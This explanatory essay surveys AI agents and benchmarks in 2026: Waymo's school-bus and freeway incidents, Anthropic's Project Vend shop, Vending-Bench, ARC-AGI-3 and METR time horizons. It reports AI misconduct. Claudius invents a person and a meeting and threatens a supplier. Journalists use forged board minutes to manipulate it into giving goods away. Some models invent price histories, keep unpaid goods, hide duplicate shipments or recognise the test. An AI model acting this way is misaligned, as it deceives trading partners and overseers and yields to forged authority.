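One of these had a different cause, a remote assistance agent's mistake. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin, the first vehicle to do so. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, so drivers who know what a stop arm means do not always obey it.

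The repair may therefore have removed one cause of the behaviour without ending it. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the recall was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. This is encouraging, though schools are closed for part of that period and a violation may not lead to a citation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman counted two failed fixes and asked how anyone could trust the next company that says a problem is fixed. He also noted that Waymo had refused the district's request to suspend service during school bus hours.

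### Crashes per million miles

Measuring how dangerous the cars are overall requires a crash rate per mile driven, which incidents like these do not provide. The most extensive comparison with human drivers is Waymo's own. Its latest edition covers 271.3 million miles travelled without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
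|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row amounts to about three crashes over the whole distance, where human drivers would have had about 58. There were 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. The counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

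Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that NHTSA requires, and calculates human crash rates from police records and mileage data for the same areas. It then weights the human rates toward the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. The human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so comparing the same car with a national average could make it look much better or worse.

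Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32 per cent of crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be roughly three-quarters lower. Empty taxis have no passengers to injure, but this cannot explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

A more serious limitation is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A comparison with that average shows what happens when Waymo replaces typical driving, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo says nobody has good data on how many miles such drivers cover. It does cite a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that separately compared its taxis with newer cars, which have better safety features. The taxis had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than those cars,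 but the insurer Swiss Re carried out the study in collaboration with Waymo.

Waymo has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals and offers its data for download, so outsiders can check the calculations. The results are strong evidence that its service causes fewer injuries than average human driving on the same city streets. They don't include freeways, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. They also combine many software versions, so a fault in a new release may hardly affect the total. Violations that don't cause a collision, such as illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone, are not counted.

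### Where the cars may drive

Waymo operated in 13 areas of the United States by November 2026, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The company said it provided more than half a million trips a week, in a statement quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

There appears to be no published figure for how often the cars requested remote assistance. Waymo says that this assistance is for "certain challenging or uncommon situations" and that an outside audit found its cars to be autonomous by the industry's standards. The rate still matters because it would show how much the service depends on people. At half a million trips a week, one request per hundred trips would be about 30 an hour, which a small office could handle, while one request per trip would be about 3,000 an hour. The crash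 figures can't show which rate is closer to the truth, because they measure the software and the staff together.

Waymo's service included freeways in only five of its 13 areas, and it had problems on them twice in 2026. On 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to the recall filing, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first fault would be a conflict of priorities, as with the school buses, and the second would be an error of perception.

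Rides resumed in July with new software. On 5 November, three cars entered another construction zone. The next day, one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic while officers cleared debris from the road. A human driver would have understood that the patrol cars were there to keep everyone behind them. No public finding yet explains why the software did not respond correctly. California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company suspended freeway rides everywhere else too.

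Waymo kept running on city streets. A taxi company's product does not have to work everywhere, so the company can withdraw from roads that cause trouble while engineers change the software. Waymo also did this in May, when it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Brachman and Levesque's argument from the unforeseen applies to taxis too, but Waymo's record suggests that, within a bounded domain, a system can drive millions of miles a week with few serious crashes if people handle much of the unforeseen for it. Some of these people respond to the cars' requests for guidance, while others decide where the cars may go. Such a system is far from a general agent, and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, uses self-driving cars to argue against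 the claim that general intelligence has arrived.

The arrangement depends on someone recognising that a situation is unusual. The dark traffic lights triggered requests for help from the cars, but the patrol cars on the freeway apparently did not. The highway patrol said it had no communication with Waymo during the incident, and several officers had to block the taxi's path with their cars before it stayed back.

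## Project Vend: a language model runs a shop

Unlike a driverless taxi, a shopkeeper often has to work out whether someone is trying to take advantage of them. In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety.

### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

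The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, a few stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the first report on the trial, calls the agent Claudius. Its instructions were to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers and selling them, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The harness let Claudius search the web, send emails, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Claudius could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history would not fit into the model's input. It decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose emails were never sent outside the experiment. Nearly all the customers worked for Anthropic, and many of them tried to make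 the agent misbehave.

### Cubes, discounts and a blue blazer

Claudius did some things well. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that someone had asked for, and it refused requests for dangerous items. After an employee jokingly ordered a tungsten cube, others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost and sold many at a loss, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth.

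Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would bear the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and continued to do so after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95.

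Customers talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25 per cent off when they made up 99 per cent of its customers. With that discount, almost every customer would pay $7.50 for a $10 item that cost the shop $8. Claudius called the employee's point excellent and announced that it would end the codes, but was offering them again within days. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

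On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that the date was 1 April, and its notes recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security explained that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. After that it stopped claiming to be a person.

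Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or why it ended, but notes that parts of the set-up were deceptive. Claudius had been told that it was using email when it was using Slack. A model that keeps notes may also later mistake its own fiction, such as the invented meeting, for a record of events.

Anthropic thought it could fix or reduce many of the other failures with clearer instructions, better search and software for tracking customers. It blamed the discounts on Claude's training as a helpful assistant. Stronger prompts might reduce the discounts soon, and further training that rewards sound business decisions might help later. Anthropic had no such remedy for the identity episode.

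### A manager for the shopkeeper

Anthropic's second report, *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes a trial of these repairs. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had customer records, a web browser, reminders and an inventory that showed what it had paid for each item. It could collect payment before ordering, though a person still had to approve its purchases. It was instructed to research prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer.

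The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. They led to higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

A second agent, called Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set targets for Claudius. The number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half, but Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It refused more than 100 requests for leniency towards customers and approved about eight times as many. In one message, it set a revenue target of $15,000, reported $2,649.20 so far and miscalculated the remainder by $63.55. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash, which ran on the same underlying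 model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A third agent, which designed and sold branded clothing, was more useful because its job was clearly separate.

Customers could still persuade the agents to do unwise things. One employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the organisation had voted to name the chief executive agent "Big Dawg". Claudius believed him, then confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire him as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

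Both agents were also ready to fix a price in advance for 400 pounds of onions that the customer would buy in January, until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Few adults know about that law, so missing it was hardly a failure of common sense. But the draft contract also committed the shop to pay the difference if the price of onions rose, and a cautious shopkeeper would have asked what the shop could gain by taking that risk.

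### The newsroom trial

In November 2025 Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists try both versions. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine and recorded its contents, described the three-week trial in an article that To Vima reprinted. Buyers paid on an honour system.

The first version, on Sonnet 3.7, enforced its rules while only a few people were using the chat. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One spent more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius declared a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. It ended up more than $1,000 in debt, although the newspaper returned the PlayStation.

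After a week, the second version took over, with Sonnet 4.5 as shopkeeper and Seymour Cash as manager. It refused price cuts for a while. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced a document purporting to prove that the business existed to bring joy to the newsroom, along with forged board minutes suspending Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. The agents discussed the papers, accepted them and made everything free again, although Cash had only recently ended the previous giveaway.

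Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested the growing history of instructions and conversations had made it easier for Claudius to lose track of its goals. Anthropic also said this model had fewer safeguards than those it offers the public. The journalists were trying to break the system, as Anthropic wanted, so the trial does not show how the shop would have done with ordinary customers.

### A shop with rent to pay

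Andon Labs opened a full-sized shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. An agent called Luna, which initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, managed it with a budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna found decorators, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants, although Andon Labs was the staff's legal employer. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

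*Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (Spider's Web, 2026) relays a New York Times report of several odd decisions. Luna ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet but put them on sale in the shop. The goods had no price labels, so customers had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna. Mistakes in the staff rota closed the shop for several days.

According to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg, the shop soon lost about $13,000, and Luna calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day. One assistant working eight hours at $23, the middle of the reported pay range, adds $184. That leaves about $66 for all other expenses, so $500 in sales would not be enough unless the goods cost almost nothing.

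Luna still had memory problems in August. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarised a local reporter's visit, during which there were no customers. The losses may not all be Luna's fault, since many boutiques run by people also fail and there was no similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

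### Vending-Bench and the missing delivery

Andon Labs had started with a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which gave each model $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day. The model had tools for stocking the machine and setting prices. It ordered goods by emailing wholesalers, and another language model wrote their replies. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and the score was the model's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Each model did five runs, and one person did a single five-hour run.

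| Player | Average final net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Every model had runs that failed, often after the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived, and failed. A person would probably have checked again in the afternoon. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had collapsed and declared it closed. When it was still charged the $2 daily fee, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and eventually gave him one second to pay $30,926.50. In its worst run, o3-mini described its actions in text for about 1,300 messages without using its tools.

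Backlund and Petersson doubt that full memory was the cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically stopped making sales 51 days after its memory filled up, and across nine models the date memory filled and the date sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.17. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory. These results weaken the companies' explanation of the newsroom trial but do not rule it out. Once the memory is full, each new message pushes out an old one, so losing an important fact could do damage weeks later.

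In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the simulated business runs for a year and the score is its final bank balance. Suppliers may cheat, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428, well ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had led its rivals with about $8,000, according to Futurism. All these scores are far below the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could make, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, though that figure is a calculation and not the score of a person who took the test.

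### Why the simulated shop makes money

Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model than the first Claudius, finished the simulation with an average score more than four times its starting money. This was partly because the original test valued unsold stock at what the agent had paid for it. An agent that bought tungsten cubes, for example, would show no loss on them until it sold them for less than it had paid. Only one of the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash, and most of the remaining apparent profit was unsold stock. Vending-Bench 2 removed this problem by counting only money.

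Simulated buyers are also much easier to deal with. Each product has a normal price, a normal number of daily sales and a number for how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose eight people a day buy a drink at $2, and each 1 per cent increase in price reduces sales by 1.5 per cent. Raising the price by 25 per cent, to $2.50, reduces sales by 37.5 per cent, to five a day. The simulated buyers do not ask for discount codes or present forged minutes. They also turn up without advertising, whereas Andon Market had to attract people from the street.

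A real shop also costs far more to run than a vending machine. GPT-6 Astra's simulated profit for a year would pay Andon Market's rent for two months. A real shop has more space to sell things in, but it has to sell far more before it makes a profit.

High scores may also depend on conduct that would get a real business into trouble with its suppliers, who might sue or stop delivering. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories when negotiating, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), that earlier model behaved better and earned less than its predecessors. But it also did worse on one of Andon Labs' robot tests, so its better conduct may not explain its lower earnings.

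Models can also recognise the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays a post in which Andon Labs said that Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the original paper, including its method for calculating demand. This contamination does not seem to have helped. The model suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and came twelfth.

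Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has models start real online businesses instead of selling to simulated customers. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses on its page were losing money, with a combined 12 sales and $2,742 in losses. New businesses often start with a loss, so these figures are better evidence of how hard it is to find customers than of how the models will do in the long run.

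### Tools, agreeableness or common sense?

Better tools probably account for much of the improvement in routine trading. An agent that can see what a cube cost is less likely to sell it at a loss. The compulsory price check made Claudius use knowledge it probably already had, that shops must cover their costs, just as the instructions did with the car wash question. But Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, while its staff were growing tired of asking for discounts. To separate these effects, Anthropic would have to test the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old ones.

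Training to be agreeable is a good explanation for the discounts and refunds. Claudius accepted the argument against its staff discount and still brought the discount back, so it did not simply fail to understand. Anthropic suspects that this training caused many of the problems, because the models acted like a friend who wants to be nice. But agreeableness does not explain why Claudius failed to sell the Irn-Bru or ignored the customer who mentioned the free Coke Zero. Poor tools do not explain the Irn-Bru mistake either, because Claudius could look up the price. It seems to have missed what the offer meant for a business whose purpose was profit, which is much closer to a failure of common sense.

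The forged board papers are harder to classify. People fall for forged documents too, and an agent inclined to please will accept a weak excuse for doing what its customers want. Still, most adults would be suspicious of a document that gives free goods to the people presenting it, and would check with someone else. The agents could have asked people at Andon Labs.

Claude Fable 5.2's poor result suggests that making an agent more suspicious would not be enough. A shopkeeper has to distrust the forged minutes and still accept a genuine instruction from the owner. Researchers could test this like the car wash question, with pairs of requests that differ only in whether the sender has the authority to make them.

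## ARC-AGI-3: learning unfamiliar games without instructions

Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the paper that described its simulated vending business. The AI researcher François Chollet designs tests on which such recall should be of little help. His latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of new games without instructions.

### Skill and experience

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, relative to its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalise. Skill alone does not measure intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can produce a program that is good at almost any given task and useless at the next. If one program plays a card game well after ten games and another needs ten million to play equally well, the first is more intelligent by this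 definition. KataGo needed millions of games to learn Go, so its strength is little evidence of how quickly it could learn something else.

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, appeared with that paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds, and that year's winner solved 24 per cent. Competition entries must run on limited computing power, and commercial models have scored much higher. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5 per cent on the first test and 95.8 per cent on the second.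 The foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, believes that some of this progress came from training on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the tests' colour code in its reasoning (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although the prompt had not mentioned it.

### A game with no rulebook

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, has 135 small games, 25 of them public. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

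A model learns from its prompt that it is playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning. It has to explore, work out how the game behaves, infer the goal, and then plan and carry out a solution. The foundation calls inferring the goal "goal-setting", which overstates the ability, since the player discovers the designer's goal rather than choosing its own.

The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only very basic knowledge, for example that objects persist and collide, things fall, and some objects pursue goals. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore almost the opposite of the car wash question, which a model gets wrong by failing to use a fact that everyone knows. A high score on these games is evidence that a system can learn, but little evidence that it has most commonsense knowledge.

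### Counting moves

The score depends on how many actions a player uses, as well as on how many levels it completes. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the AI system takes a actions, its score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Suppose h is 20. A system that takes 40 actions scores (20/40)² = 0.25, or 25 per cent. At 100 actions it would score 4 per cent, and the foundation stops a run there, because it allows models only five times the human number. A system that takes 16 actions has a ratio of 1.25, which the formula reduces to 1.15 before squaring, for a score of about 132 per cent. (The paper's text gives the maximum as 115 per cent, so the text and the formula disagree.)

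Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2, and so on, for a total of 15. Suppose a system matches the human action count on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third and never finishes the fourth. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25)/15 = 25 per cent, even though it completed three of the five levels. A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 6/15 or 40 per cent, so efficient play on easy levels cannot make up for missing the hard ones. The overall score is the average across games.

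This rule counts only actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them without penalty. The foundation chose to measure actions because it can count them the same way for people and machines, and because the count penalises a player that tries everything.

### What people score

To find h, the foundation recruited 486 members of the public and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten first-time players tried each game. A game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level, and the foundation sent the remaining games back to their developers. For each level, h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An earlier version of the scoring used the second-best player's count. A commenter on the forum Hacker News objected that this compared models with an unusually good player.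 The foundation switched to the median in its April revision.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, which means that at least two people solved each game, not that an average person solves them all. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

Both figures can be right. Suppose ten people try a game with a single level, and five finish it, in 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 actions. The median is 20, so the first three get full marks, the fourth gets 44 per cent and the fifth gets 25 per cent. The five who gave up get nothing. People can solve the game, but the average score across all ten is 37 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, which makes its models look better. But its estimate appears to cover only the public games, and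 the private ones are harder for people too, so the average on those may be even lower.

### From half a per cent to all of it

The table shows how scores rose during 2026. The early rows give scores on the "semi-private" set of 55 games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

| Month | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | common to all models | 0.50% |
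| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | common to all models | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | common to all models | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | common to all models | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | adapter that preserves its reasoning | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | not stated | 97.46% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | not stated | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | not stated | 99.09% |
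| November | GPT-6.2 | not stated | 100.00% |

The March figure uses the revised human baseline. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that only one of that model's reasoning settings was tested because the testing window was short, so its best score might have been higher. The last four rows come from the results page, which does not name the set-up. That page lists GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent, close to the figure with the adapter, so the later scores were probably also obtained with adapters.

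The gains did not reach every model. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scored 89 per cent on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but 2.82 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Grok 4.7 scored 90.2 and 10.05 per cent respectively. Solving puzzles that come with all the examples evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can find evidence for itself.

Astra's efficiency surprised the test's designers, who had expected a model that could finish the games to need many more actions than a person, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra beat the human median on 96 per cent of levels and used 51.7 per cent fewer actions on average. Models seem either to miss how a game works or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people.

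Astra's notes support this account because they describe a model of the game, which a player searching blindly would not need. Astra invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the steps it still planned to take. In a separate trial that let it write code, it built a route-finder for the maze game, added rules for combat and then for patrols, and wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened.

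However, the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $342 per game if it played each of the 55 games once, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

### Whose memory?

Astra's two scores differ by 37 points because of the harness, and researchers disagree about which score to use. When ARC-AGI-3 began, its official leaderboard did not allow special harnesses because the foundation had seen how much a hand-built one could distort the results. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0 on another. The foundation concluded that such help does not carry over to unfamiliar games. But neither game is among the three that the paper says the harness designers were targeting, so if that list is complete, the harness did carry over to one game.

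In July OpenAI raised a different objection. The official test discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, and once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI reran the model with two settings from its own products. One kept the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

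Unlike a harness built for the test, these settings contain no hints about the games. OpenAI argues that memory is part of the agent. It makes little sense to measure how well an agent learns from experience while deleting what it has learned, and the human testers kept their memories between moves.

Chollet largely agreed. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out software made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but considered this acceptable if they report their settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes two results, one from each of two setups. The Standard harness gives every model the same interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own method for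 preserving hidden reasoning and condensing long conversations.

The argument for a common set-up is that without one, nobody can tell whether a better score comes from the model or its memory system, and Astra's results show how much this matters.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
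| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The bottom row also suggests that retained reasoning doesn't fully explain the gain, because the adapter added more than 60 points even with reasoning switched off, when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. Most of that gain presumably came from how the adapter handled the rest of the conversation, though ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

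Several published comparisons have mixed results from different set-ups. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2 for Claude Opus 5, and mentioned Astra's different harness only in a footnote. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still far above Sol's 7.8. The Decoder's claim that Sol had beaten Opus 5 has another flaw, because it compares Sol's 38.3 per cent on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2 on the harder semi-private ones.

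The adapter score is the right one for judging whether an AI agent that people can use can learn these games as efficiently as a person. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers cannot use OpenAI's adapter, but this matters only for ranking the models. The Standard harness is fairer for ranking, although it favours models that are good at writing notes to themselves. Even Astra's lower score is above OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

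### Could the models have practised?

Neither harness shows what a model did before the test. This is a serious gap because Chollet's definition measures efficiency relative to experience, while the scoring formula contains only h and a. A model that had practised on a million similar games would get the same score as one that had never seen anything like them, if both made the same moves.

As a precaution, ARC Prize gave the private games mostly different mechanics from the public ones. The designers also checked for games that were too alike by writing programs to solve them. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. The official leaderboard is meant for systems that have not been specially prepared for the benchmark.

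But the foundation can enforce this only "to the extent possible", since it does not control what developers train on. Its paper describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The same could be done with games. OpenAI's statement that its changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3" refers to the harness settings, not to Astra's training. Anthropic did not explain Opus 5's sudden improvement, and The Decoder considers targeted training a plausible factor (*Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*). Practice on similar games cannot be ruled out for any of the leading models, though there is no direct evidence of it.

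Such practice would make the result weaker but not worthless. If the private games are as varied as the designers intended, a model could not pass by memorising solutions and would have to learn something more general, such as how to investigate an unfamiliar grid game. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games before and brought similar habits with them. It is unclear whether those habits would help the model with anything other than grid games. In one encouraging example reported by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and that data may have included a good deal about its predecessor.

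### A world with fixed rules

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 per cent, even as users complained of faults in it. ARC Prize calls the result a "step-function change" but says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", or artificial general intelligence. Executives at OpenAI and Nvidia were less cautious. ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and Chollet had said much the same in 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which criticises his approach, warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

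The games are also much tidier than the situations in which Claudius and the driverless taxis went wrong. The same action in the same state always has the same result, the rules don't change, and the game shows when the player has completed a level. An agent running a shop may never find out whether it set the right price, and its customers may lie to it.

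## Long tasks and freelance jobs: how much agents finish alone

Programmers and freelance designers have to judge when their work is good enough, sometimes after days of effort, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3's games can see when a level is over. Two tests measure how much programming and freelance work agents can finish without help, and their results differ widely.

### Timing people, then testing models

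The first test comes from METR, a research nonprofit. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mainly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

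Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Each model then attempted each task about eight times in a harness, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. If p is the probability of success on a task of length t, the curve is equivalent to

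p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The left side is the odds of success. For each model, the fit estimates h, the 50 per cent time horizon, and β, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The odds are even when t equals h.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50 per cent horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 49 minutes, a sixth as long. The odds of success are one to one at the longer horizon and four to one at the shorter. On this curve, the odds quadruple whenever the task becomes six times shorter, which makes β about 0.77.

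| Length of task | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |
| 4.9 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 49 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 8 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 minute | 81 to 1 | 99% |

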